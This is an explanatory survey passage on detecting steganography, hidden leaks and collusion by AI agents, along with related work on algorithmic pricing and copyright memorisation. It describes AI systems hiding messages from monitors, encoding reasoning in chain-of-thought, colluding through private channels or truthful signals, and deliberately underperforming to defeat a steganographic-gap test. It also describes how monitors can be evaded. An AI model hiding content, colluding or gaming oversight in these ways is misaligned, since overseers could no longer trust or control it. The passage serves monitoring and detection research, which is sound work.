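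The warden's advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "hidden" when the text contains a hidden message and when it doesn't. An advantage of 0.02, for example, means a balanced accuracy of 51%. A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient warden, which makes innocent texts and texts with hidden messages computationally indistinguishable, as described earlier.

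Schemes that meet these definitions exist, and researchers have built some on language models. In the longer 2009 version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganography in their sense requires one-way functions and the ability to sample innocent messages. The innocent messages must also be somewhat unpredictable, because if Alice may only write "I am well", she can't hide anything in the wording.

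Many detectors are classifiers trained on examples of text with and without hidden messages. Their accuracy depends on the hiding methods and kinds of text in those examples, and *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that it falls when the text being checked comes from a different distribution. A detector that can distinguish AI text from human text may also fail at this task, because the same model can write both the ordinary message and the one with hidden content.

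### When the auditor knows the exact distribution of messages

The definitions so far concern whether a message has hidden content at all. An auditor may also want to know how much private information a system's messages reveal. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) consider an AI assistant on a user's device that can read private emails and health records. The assistant hands routine tasks to an AI agent in the cloud. If an attacker has tampered with the assistant, its messages could signal, without mentioning health, whether a health record contains a certain diagnosis.

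The auditor in the analysis reads every message that leaves the device and knows how often each private record occurs, how an honest assistant would behave, which attacks to suspect, and the exact probability of every message. The auditor doesn't know which private record lay behind each message.

Pandey and colleagues measure the leak by mutual information, the average number of bits that a message reveals about the private record. If the record is a yes or no with equal odds, a message that is independent of it reveals 0 bits, and one that always identifies it reveals 1 bit. They prove that when the auditor knows only the distribution of records and the distribution of messages, the leak could be any value from 0 to a maximum that depends on the two distributions. The maximum is 0 only if the record or the message never varies.

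To see why, suppose that half of the users have a diagnosis, and that half of the messages end in 1 and half in 0. Count the final digit as matching if it is 1 for a user with the diagnosis or 0 for a user without it. If the digit matches half of the time, it reveals nothing about the diagnosis. If it matches 90% of the time, it reveals 0.53 bits, and if it always matches, it reveals 1 bit. In all three cases, the auditor sees equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

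A less even message distribution leaves less room for a leak, but several messages together can reveal more than the single-message limit suggests. If one message has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3, a single message can reveal at most 0.459 bits about a fair yes-or-no fact. Two rounds with independent facts can reveal more than twice as much, up to 1.394 bits if the sender knows both facts in advance and up to 1.099 bits if it learns the second only after sending the first message.

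When there is a series of messages, the auditor can check the distribution of the whole transcript. Suppose an honest sender ends each message with a new random digit, while a tampered one picks a random digit and uses it in two messages. Each message looks normal on its own, but the repetition reveals the difference. To escape this check, a sender must reproduce the distribution of entire transcripts.

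### Two senders that behave identically

Pandey and colleagues constructed two senders to show that also checking whether an assistant does its job properly isn't enough to detect hidden content. Each sender reads a report of a technical incident and must pass it to the right one of 16 teams, all equally likely. The report also contains a private bit, 0 or 1 with equal odds, that is unrelated to the correct team. The sender's message names the team and adds one digit that the task doesn't need.

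The honest sender picks the digit by tossing a fair coin, while the leaking sender copies the private bit. Both always give the correct route, and for every route both send 0 and 1 equally often. The true routes, the messages and the receiver's actions therefore have the same joint distribution for both senders, so no test on them can tell the senders apart. But the honest sender's message reveals only the route, which is 4 bits of information about the report, while the leaking sender's message also reveals the private bit, for a total of 5.

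An auditor who also knows the private bit behind each message can tell the leaking sender from the honest one. The leaking sender's digit always matches the bit and the honest sender's matches it half of the time, so the total variation distance is 1/2 and the best balanced accuracy from one message is 75%. An honest sender would match ten bits in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. Trusted logs could show which private record goes with each message, and replaying requests can also limit what a sender leaks. But even with trusted logs, an auditor could miss a leak if the sender and receiver share a secret key, because the receiver may learn the bit from messages that are independent of it for anyone without the key.

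Pandey and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 64 invented incident reports. They altered the sender so that its messages revealed a private bit, although each message was still an ordinary output of the honest model. The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The tampering hardly affected routing accuracy, with 98.60% of the incidents going to the right team, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender.

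Monitors based on structure, characters or how surprising the text was had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than chance. A monitor built with knowledge of how the tampering worked reached 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. The estimated total variation distance between tampered and ordinary messages was 0.189 for a single message, which caps the AUROC at 0.671, so this monitor was close to the best possible on single messages.

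The monitor had something to detect only because the honest messages were not fully discreet. The prompt forbade disclosing administrative details, but 18.8% of the honest messages stated at least one. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case, this kind of tampering changes the message distribution in proportion to how much honest messages already reveal about the private bit. The tampering would therefore be harder to detect if the honest model were more discreet.

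They also tested a leaking sender designed to keep the distribution of messages for each route almost unchanged. The receiver still recovered the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and the informed monitor's AUROC on batches of 16 fell from 0.972 to 0.540.

### Reducing messages to a canonical form

A warden who can't detect hidden content may still be able to remove it by rewriting the letters. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. Pandey and colleagues propose a more systematic version for AI agents, in which a trusted program works out which instruction the receiver would take from the message, then replaces the whole message with one fixed wording for that instruction.

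In the incident example there are 17 wordings, one for each route and one for messages that the receiver would reject. The receiver's decisions stay the same, including its mistakes. The message can't carry more than log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits, however elaborate the original was.

That limit alone would still leave room for a private bit, but the task itself provides a stronger guarantee. If the route is always correct, the rewritten message depends only on the route, so it reveals nothing more about the report. To signal anything else, the sender has to misroute an incident. Pandey and colleagues prove that if a share ε of incidents goes to the wrong place, and the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 within each route, the message reveals at most 2ε bits about the private bit beyond what the route reveals. Nobody can guess the bit correctly more than 50% + ε of the time. The guarantee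 holds for every sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver.

The tampered Qwen sender misrouted 1.40% of incidents, which limits the leak to 0.028 bits and correct guesses of the hidden bit to 51.4%. After the rewriting, the receiver's method recovered the bit correctly 49.95% of the time, down from 100%.

This remedy works only if the receiver needs nothing beyond a choice from a fixed list. The guarantee doesn't cover free text, which an assistant needs to explain a contract or summarise a meeting. It also doesn't cover anything outside the text, such as the timing of emails, which Hopper and colleagues mention might carry a message.

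### Why there is no reference sample for model reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies three ways a model could reason in text that a monitor can't follow, including linguistic drift and steganography. In linguistic drift, the model develops its own way of expressing ideas, and the text becomes visibly hard to understand. In steganography, the text looks ordinary, but subtle choices of wording carry the real reasoning.

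The warden's tests all compare a message with innocent ones. A prison warden could collect letters from people who have no plan to escape, but no one can do the equivalent for a model's reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this approach is circular, because collecting innocent reasoning would require knowing which texts contain no hidden content, which is what we needed the sample to find out. Another model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

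Developers therefore often ask another model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This can miss hidden content, since a good scheme produces text that looks normal, and it can also raise false alarms. Anwar and colleagues show an oddly worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt to encode something. Strange wording can be a by-product of training. For instance, if training rewards only the final answer, a meaningless phrase that does no harm may persist. By the likelihood-ratio rule, odd text is evidence of hidden content only if it is more common in reasoning with hidden content than in reasoning without it. Nobody has a certified sample from which to estimate that.

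### The steganographic gap

Hidden content is useful only to a reader who can decode it, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing what two readers can do with the same text. The receiver may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. When the text is a model's reasoning, the receiver is the model itself. Both readers attempt a task with known answers, once with the text and once without it.

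Let U be the best average score that a reader can achieve. The usable information in the text, for that reader, is the improvement it brings:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's, I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the receiver's improvement that the sentinel doesn't get.

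Suppose two models, the receiver and the sentinel, answer yes-or-no questions, and both score 50% without the text. With the text, the receiver scores 90% and the sentinel 60%. The improvements are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. If the sentinel also reached 90%, the gap would be 0. The gap would be negative if a weaker sentinel rose from 30% to 80%, because it would gain 50 points, 10 more than the receiver.

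This method can tell the two incident senders apart even when the message distribution doesn't help. Suppose the task is to guess the private bit. With the leaking sender, a receiver who knows what the digit means improves from 50% to 100% accuracy, while a sentinel who treats the digit as noise stays at 50%. With the honest sender, neither improves. This doesn't contradict Pandey and colleagues' theorem, because the examiner scores the guesses against the true bit, which the auditor in their theorem doesn't have.

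### Tests of the gap

The models that Anwar and colleagues studied could do only rudimentary steganography, so the researchers added the codes themselves. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote its reasoning on maths problems, general-knowledge questions and coin-flip puzzles. The researchers enciphered a share of the words before showing the text to the sentinel, while the receiver saw the original. When the sentinel was the same model as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. A smaller sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B, produced negative gaps when few words were enciphered, because readable reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver.

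They also trained models to use codewords for heads and tails while keeping track of a coin. One model learned four codewords, another learned two of those four, and a third learned none. With the four-codeword model as receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew no codewords, 0.29 when it knew two, and about 0 when it was the same model as the receiver. Giving a sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap and helped it work out the codewords more often.

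In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 learned to write enciphered reasoning about programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the task was to recover that input. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the sentinel than with the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models of the same family read such text in partly the same way.

The researchers supplied all of these codes, so the results show that the gap responds to hidden content, but not how often models hide content unprompted. Hiding a given message may also be much easier for a model than reasoning in hidden form, according to the title of *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026).

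Anwar and colleagues also compared the gap with a test Anthropic has used. Anthropic had a second model paraphrase the reasoning, then trained one copy of the original base model on the reasoning as written and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have carried something that paraphrasing removed. The test assumes that paraphrasing removes hidden content and nothing else.

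To check the assumption, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to convey an applicant's nationality in six different ways in summaries of loan applications. Nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. Before any paraphrasing, the receiver of the summaries always decided correctly.

| What carried the signal (two ways each) | Receiver's accuracy after a mild paraphrase | After a thorough paraphrase | Steganographic gap before paraphrasing |
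|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% | 34–52 points |
| Choice of words or sentence form | 50–84% | 38–52% | 27–28 points |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% | 28–48 points |

The mild paraphrase fully removed only one of the six signals. The thorough one disrupted the signals in formatting and wording but damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries. In one summary, a year's expenses became a month's, with the figure unchanged. Neither paraphrase removed the signals carried by meaning, since a faithful paraphrase has to preserve meaning. If the two copies in Anthropic's test perform equally well, the hidden content may have survived the paraphrase, or there may have been none. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have removed a code or just damaged the facts. The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals.

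### What the gap depends on

The measured gap depends on how well the sentinel performs. For one of the formatting signals, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, when the finances alone should have allowed 70%. The unfamiliar style of the summaries had lowered its accuracy. When Anwar and colleagues had the sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so much of the 52-point gap did not come from hidden content.

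The examiner also has to choose a task that involves the hidden content. In another test, the researchers used a cipher that changed letters but not numbers. The sentinel could still read the numbers, so it did about as well as the receiver when asked for the answer to a maths problem. It did much worse than the receiver when asked whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. An examiner who had set only the maths task would have found almost no gap. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks that covers the main threats, but someone still has to anticipate what a model might hide.

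A receiver that knows about the test could deliberately underperform to shrink the gap. Ignoring the text would look suspicious, so it would have to estimate how well the sentinel is doing and match it. Keeping the sentinel's identity secret makes that harder. The test also misses information that the receiver acts on only later, and it requires that the examiner can give both readers the same text and observe their responses safely.

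A harmful text can have a gap of 0. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries that were negative in tone for English applicants and positive for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The untrained base model and the trained model both predicted the loan decisions from these summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The trained model discriminated by nationality, but any capable reader could infer its verdict from the tone.

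A positive gap shows that the text helps the receiver more than the sentinel, but it doesn't prove that the model meant to hide anything. The sentinel may simply be less capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists even with very capable ones, a hidden code becomes the more likely explanation.

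## Can collusion be told from independent decisions?

Companies collude when they coordinate instead of competing, for example by jointly keeping prices high. If two sellers charge the same high price, they may be colluding, or they may have similar costs and have set their prices independently. An observer can see the price but not the reason for it. Sellers can collude without exchanging any messages, even hidden ones, because each can see the other's prices and respond to them.

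### Two explanations for the same prices

Suppose two shops sell identical jars of honey. Each day ten customers buy one jar each from the cheaper shop, and nobody will pay more than £8. If the prices are equal, each shop gets five customers. The shops price in whole pounds, and for a year both charge £8.

In one version of the story, a jar costs each shop £7. Each shop earns £5 a day and can't earn more by changing its price alone, because at £7 it would make no profit and at £9 it would have no customers. In the other version, a jar costs £4 and each shop earns £20 a day. A shop that cut its price to £7 would win all ten customers and earn £30, but it expects the other shop to respond by cutting to £5, which would leave each with £5 a day. The shop that cut first would gain £10 on the first day and lose £15 on every day of the price war.

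The price record is the same in both versions, so no test on it can tell them apart. An investigator would need to know what a jar costs or what each shop would do if the other cut its price. The shops' accounts contain the cost, but the response to a price cut may never appear in any record, because neither shop will cut its price if the threat works.

Pricing programs can also set high prices by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) discusses an earlier experiment in which programs raised prices by restricting output. The effect was even larger among programs with no memory, which could not have punished a competitor. Those programs may have failed to learn the best strategy.

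### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues looked for the punishment directly. They put two programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market and let them learn by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit of every price in every situation. After charging price p in situation s, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

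The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much weight the program gives future profit. A situation consists of the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the best estimate.

With a production cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was about 1.92. On a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit), the programs' profits reached 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

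The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and prices returned to their old level after about five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the firm that made it.

A competing shop may also match a rival's price cut, so a response alone is weak evidence of collusion. Two further results support punishment as the explanation. After a small forced cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period, which they would not have done if prices were just drifting back to normal. When the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit, punishment was impossible or pointless, and they priced almost competitively.

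This test requires control of the sellers' software. Calvano and colleagues could look up what each program would do in any situation, but an outside observer sees only the prices that firms charged.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy, which makes them impractical for many real firms. Language models don't need this training, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms in a similar market. In each of 300 periods, the model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but the instructions didn't suggest colluding or reveal that the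 competitor was also a program.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they told the model to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopoly's. An operator could choose either wording without thinking of collusion.

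The model's notes contained evidence beyond the prices themselves. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an earlier period and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This identifies a cause of the high prices but doesn't establish that there was an agreement, since a cautious seller acting alone might also worry about a price war.

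The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 and in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. That pattern is ambiguous too, since real firms may specialise without colluding if each is better at making one product.

### Auditing a seller's records

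A regulator who can't force a price cut can examine whether a seller passed up profit. Regret is the extra amount the seller could have earned by pricing differently, given the prices its competitor actually charged. In the honey example, a shop with costs of £4 that always charges £8 has a regret of £10 a day, because charging £7 would have earned it £30 instead of £20. With costs of £7, its regret is 0. The calculation leaves out the price war that a cut would provoke, so a seller that keeps its price up to avoid one has high regret.

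*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that a regulator can apply to the data a pricing algorithm collects. It uses calibrated regret, which considers each of the seller's prices separately. Suppose that both honey shops have costs of £4 and charge £8 on 25 days and £5 on 75 days. Each earns £875. The best single price for the whole period, £7, would have earned a shop only £750. But charging £7 on just the £8 days would have added £250 over the 100 days, so the calibrated regret is £2.50 a day.

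A test that compared the seller only with the best single price would miss this. It would also pass some algorithms that a competitor can manipulate into charging more than the competitive price, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows.

The main difficulty is estimating what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The 2024 audit required the algorithm to have some chance of charging every price, so that its records would cover them all. The 2025 audit drops this requirement. It calculates the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data, so gaps in the records count against the seller.

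A failed audit doesn't prove collusion, because an algorithm that prices badly also has high regret.

### How competition law treats parallel prices

Hartline and colleagues interpret their audit as suggesting a per se rule, under which failing the audit would itself be unlawful. Under current law, liability instead depends on whether the sellers agreed. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court ruled in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit can't proceed if it alleges nothing more. Plaintiffs therefore look for further evidence, such as contacts between competitors or prices that would make no sense for a seller acting alone. Calvano and colleagues note that this approach would miss algorithms that learn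 to collude without an agreement.

Recent action on pricing software has focused on the data competitors share. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department sued it in 2024 for using private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and any non-public data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. The evidence in such a case is the flow of data, which an investigator can trace without interpreting the prices.

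California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But the law still requires an agreement or coercion, so it probably doesn't cover two firms whose separate programs each learned to keep prices high.

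Companies may still have to explain their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### How true statements can coordinate

AI agents can collude without hiding anything in the wording of their messages, and Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, points out that some collusion uses only truthful statements. Suppose two suppliers' agents compete for a series of contracts, and one posts a true comment about either delivery or quality before each round of bidding. If the agents have a private understanding that the topic indicates who should win, the comment decides the contract. A fact-checker would approve every comment, because the harm comes from the connection between the comments and the bids.

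That connection becomes visible over many contracts. If the topic had nothing to do with the winner and each was equally likely, the two would match 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. The connection could still be innocent, since a supplier with idle lorries might both mention fast delivery and bid low because of them. To rule this out, an investigator could change the comment and see whether the bids change.

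In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues' strictest definition of collusion requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. In practice, they use a weaker definition based on observed communication and harmful actions, because an investigator can't always rerun events with a message removed.

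### Detecting collusion from behaviour

Collusion is harder to detect when the agents belong to different companies, because no company can inspect another's models. Ghanem designed a detector for this situation that uses only the agents' messages, timing and use of software tools. One part measures how much an agent's messages reveal about outcomes across repeated runs. Another shuffles the agents' names and checks whether the real pairing of agents and outcomes stands out from the shuffled ones. The alarm threshold comes from honest runs. The paper gives only placeholder figures for how well the detector works, not measurements.

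Pinsker's inequality, which also limits the detection of hidden messages, limits how well any detector can tell collusive behaviour from honest behaviour. If the relative entropy between the two is 0.005 nats, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 6% of collusion cases. If the detector sees only a quarter of the messages, and the messages are independent, the limit falls to 3.5%.

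Evidence that builds up slowly is useful only if the monitor keeps it. Ghanem notes that a detector that restarts every session will miss coordination spread over several, and suggests linking each agent's records across sessions. Researchers have little data on how well this works. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that accumulate across sessions.

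When the purpose of a task is known exactly, an auditor can measure collusion by its results. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents on tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They calculated each agent's regret, here the extra reward it could have gained by changing its own action. A suspected group with lower average regret than the other agents has an advantage. Separately, GPT-5.4 rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

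The researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models.

| Instructions to the pair | Models where the pair's advantage rose | Models where the message rating rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| None about colluding | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

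A fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 19 tosses about a third of the time, so a count of 11 is weak evidence that the private channel led to collusion. The coin lands heads at least 15 times only about 1% of the time.

Across the models, the advantage was slightly negatively correlated with the message rating, so suspicious messages were a poor guide to harmful actions. Some agents planned to collude but then mostly acted cooperatively. The audit also requires the auditor to know which agents to suspect, and it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the benefit of an extra channel, which would help an honest pair too.

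### Detecting collusion from internal activations

An operator that runs all the agents can also examine the models' internal activations. Rose and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, on committees of four agents in which two secretly tried to steer the vote. They then applied it, without retraining, to a blackjack game where one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. They tried five ways of combining evidence from the four agents. For each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, though no single method was best for all four. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committee task, identified 11 of 20 collusive games.

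In the committees used for training, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. The probe might therefore have learned to recognise the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method did not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

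Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe that counted refusers as honest. The probe separated refusers from colluders perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input. It also flagged 59% of the runs where agents had the instruction but never acted on it. They trained a third probe on agents that all received the same instruction and were free to join or refuse, so it couldn't rely on the instruction.

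| Detector, applied before the committee voted | Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by the original method | 6% |
| Probe that counts refusers as honest | 86% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% |
| Better of two language models reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Classifier using only the option each agent argued for in public | 5% |

Timing matters because a simple rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detects nothing before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for that option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman present the last detector in the table as the best possible detector based on public positions. Monitors that read the full discussion can do better, and one language model caught five times as many attempts.

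The probe trained on free choices comes closest to detecting a decision to collude, but misses more than half of attempts. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned models to collude without instruction. The probe that counts refusers as honest ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its existing alarm threshold, it flagged 21% to 28% of the runs without colluders, as well as every run with them. An operator would have to reset the threshold using honest runs from the new setting.

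Collusion that nobody requested or trained is harder to assess. Rose and colleagues found that their probes worked only partly in other researchers' environments where collusion had emerged without instructions. In one of these, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In a different set of episodes, where the agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored at chance, while a simple classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89.

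## Can copied text be told from independent work?

Matching text doesn't prove copying, because two writers may have described the same facts or used the same source. In the 1980s, a Kansas telephone company called Rural published a directory, and a publisher called Feist published a larger one that covered the same area. Feist's directory had 1,309 listings identical to Rural's. Most of these were weak evidence of copying, since two honest compilers would print the same number for the same subscriber. But Rural had included some fake subscribers to catch copiers, and four of them appeared in Feist's directory. An independent compiler would almost never invent the same person with the same number, so those four listings were strong evidence of copying.

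Text can be copied even when its wording differs from the original. A translation may share no words with the original, and a paraphrase may share only a few. Whether the work was copied depends on how the writer arrived at the text, which a reader can't see from the text alone. Knowing whether a person or a language model wrote it doesn't settle the question, because either can copy.

### Access and similarity

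*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that a copyright holder must show access and substantial similarity to prove copying under US copyright law. Access means the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original, for example because it was online. The tests for similarity are vague and vary between courts. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so a cookbook's text may be protected while its method of cooking a dish is not. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist in 1991 on similar grounds, because Feist had copied only facts.

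Someone who independently creates a similar work doesn't infringe copyright. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), Ronald Selle accused the Bee Gees of taking the melody of "How Deep Is Your Love" from one of his unpublished songs. An expert witness found that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's opening theme matched the hit in pitch and position, and testified that nobody could have written the two songs independently. The jury sided with Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and an appeals court agreed. Selle had performed the song two or three times and sent it to eleven companies, but no evidence connected those copies to the Bee Gees. The band also had a tape of the session where they composed their song, which showed how the melody came about in a way that comparing the finished songs could not.

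A writer who had access to an earlier work is more likely to have copied it, even before anyone compares the two. If independent authors would often produce the same resemblance, then by Bayes' rule finding it raises the odds of copying only a little further.

People who write with a language model are in a weaker position than the Bee Gees. The model may have learned from millions of works that the user has never seen, and Cohen accepts that the user had access to those works through the model. Users also have no practical, general way to find out whether an output infringes.

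### When a match is too long to be chance

Suppose each token had one chance in ten of following the tokens before it. The probability of a particular run of ten tokens would be 1 in 10^10, so a training set of a trillion tokens would contain about 100 matches by chance. For a run of 50 tokens, the expected number of chance matches would be 10^−38. A ten-token match with a large training set is therefore weak evidence of copying, while a 50-token match is nearly conclusive, unless the passage is a stock phrase or both texts quote a third source.

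In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half of the time. To do that, a model must give the right token an average probability of about 98.6% at each step. Most of the books they tested were memorised far less.

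Outsiders can't calculate these probabilities for most commercial models, but they can ask for the text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the start of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% before it refused to continue, though it may have memorised the rest.

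The Regional Court of Munich accepted this kind of evidence in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music-rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's replies to simple prompts, and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

### Tracing an output to training documents

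If the developer provides the training data, an examiner can search it for the disputed passage. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this across trillions of tokens. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which compares tracing methods for code, describes how it works. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Software can find any string by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the data, then ranks the documents that contain them by how well their words match the output.

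A small change of wording breaks these matching stretches. Suppose a programmer's code contains the line "total = price * quantity", and a model writes "t = p * q". The calculation is the same, but the longest matches are now single symbols, which occur in countless programs. The researchers in the code-tracing comparison renamed variables in this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but badly on snippets longer than 15 tokens. On those longer snippets, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a competing method on mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives full marks when the true source comes first in the results, half marks when it comes second, and so on.

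An exact match shows that the passage was in the training data, but if hundreds of documents quote it, the match doesn't show which of them the model learned it from.

### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

Copied ideas are harder to trace, because the wording can be entirely new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work similar to 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had instead asked experts whether such ideas seemed novel and feasible. The 13 experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier paper, matching its method step for step, or borrowed significantly from one. These documents did not acknowledge their sources, and built-in plagiarism detectors failed to catch them. In separate controlled experiments, automated detectors also did poorly at catching ideas that a model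 had plagiarised on purpose.

With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The experts' verdicts are also stronger evidence of similarity than of copying. The earlier paper may well have been in the model's training data, but the model could also have arrived at an obvious combination of known methods without drawing on it. It would help to know how often the same experts would find such close precedents for proposals written by people.

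Later work treats the problem as a search for the source. The *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) lists competition entries that both match words and compare meaning. Such systems can find a paraphrased source that OLMoTrace would miss. But a system that ignores wording will also match independent papers that share an idea, so someone still has to determine whether a match is copied or independent.

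### Comparison with a model that never saw the work

Another approach is to ask what would have happened without access. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, define a property called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work c, they assume a safe model trained without access to c. In the version that Cohen analyses, the real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and output y,

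p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x),

where p is the real model's probability and safe_c is the safe model's. The same bound holds for the whole set of outputs that are substantially similar to c. If the safe model has a one in a trillion chance of producing such an output and k is 10, the real model's chance is at most about one in a billion.

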